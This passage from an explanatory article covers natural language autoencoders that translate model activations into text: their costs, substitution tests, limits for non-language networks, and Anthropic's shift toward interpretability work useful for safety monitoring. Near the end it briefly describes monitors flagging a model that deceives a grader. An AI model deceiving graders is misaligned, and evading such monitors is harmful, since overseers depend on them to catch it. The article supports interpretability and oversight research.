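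| Substitution test | Passed at all 25 layers of GPT-OSS | Only isolated trials on single activations |

NLAs have a clear advantage in breadth, since one NLA covers arithmetic, poetry and computer code without anyone writing a parser. But training and running one takes a lot of compute. Training the NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU hours. The verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for every activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need 5 million tokens of explanation for a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this compute by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. Averaging preserves information that lasts over a long stretch of text but weakens anything that appears at only one token.

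The lack of precision makes errors hard to trace. If a TPR gives the wrong vector, a researcher can look at the term for each filler and role. But the verbalizer is a large neural network, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to write a particular sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer could also infer things the activation doesn't contain.

The rabbit experiment came closest to a substitution test. The researchers replaced the activation's entire direction with the one calculated from the edited explanation, keeping only the original length. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", but only with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The researchers don't appear to have measured how well a target model predicts ordinary text when reconstructions replace its activations,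 as Gao and colleagues did with an SAE on GPT-4. The effect of the missing 20% to 40% of the variance is therefore unknown.

Even if an NLA passed, the result would mean less than it did for GPT-OSS, because the verbalizer, unlike a TPR, starts from the real activation. A fairer comparison would give the reconstructor a person's prose description of the prompt. The FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training gives a rough idea of the likely result, because the verbalizer was still imitating summaries that Claude had written from the text.

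### Networks that can't write

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, which works because the target can already write English. A protein model can only output amino acids, and a photograph classifier can only output class scores. An NLA for either would need a separate language model that learns to interpret vectors unlike its own.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs transfer to lightly retrained versions of their target model with little loss of FVE. But these versions still share most of the target's internal representations. A separate language model would have to learn those representations from scratch, and language models generally describe their own features better than those of other models.

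The first stage of training also needs text paired with the activations. Photographs have captions, a program can describe a chess position, and Swiss-Prot has entries for many proteins. These texts could give a verbalizer its initial vocabulary, but that vocabulary would have the same gaps as the texts. Reinforcement learning might fill some of the gaps by combining known words in new ways, but it might also give familiar words new meanings. If a network like AlphaZero uses a concept with no English name, the verbalizer and reconstructor could improve their score by using an arbitrary phrase for it. A reader would see fluent chess commentary and have no way to know that the phrase didn't have its usual meaning.

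False claims would also be harder to catch, because anyone can check whether a prompt mentions a white jacket, but few people can judge a sentence about an unfamiliar protein.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

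One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from the output about how the models reached an answer. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been hard, and that translating activations into text has been more practical.

A monitor can be useful even if many details in its explanations are wrong. If the explanations repeatedly mention deceiving a grader, investigators have a reason to use other methods to find out what happened. An explicitly interpretable representation has to meet a higher standard, because every part of it must mean what it appears to mean. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on text-based tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
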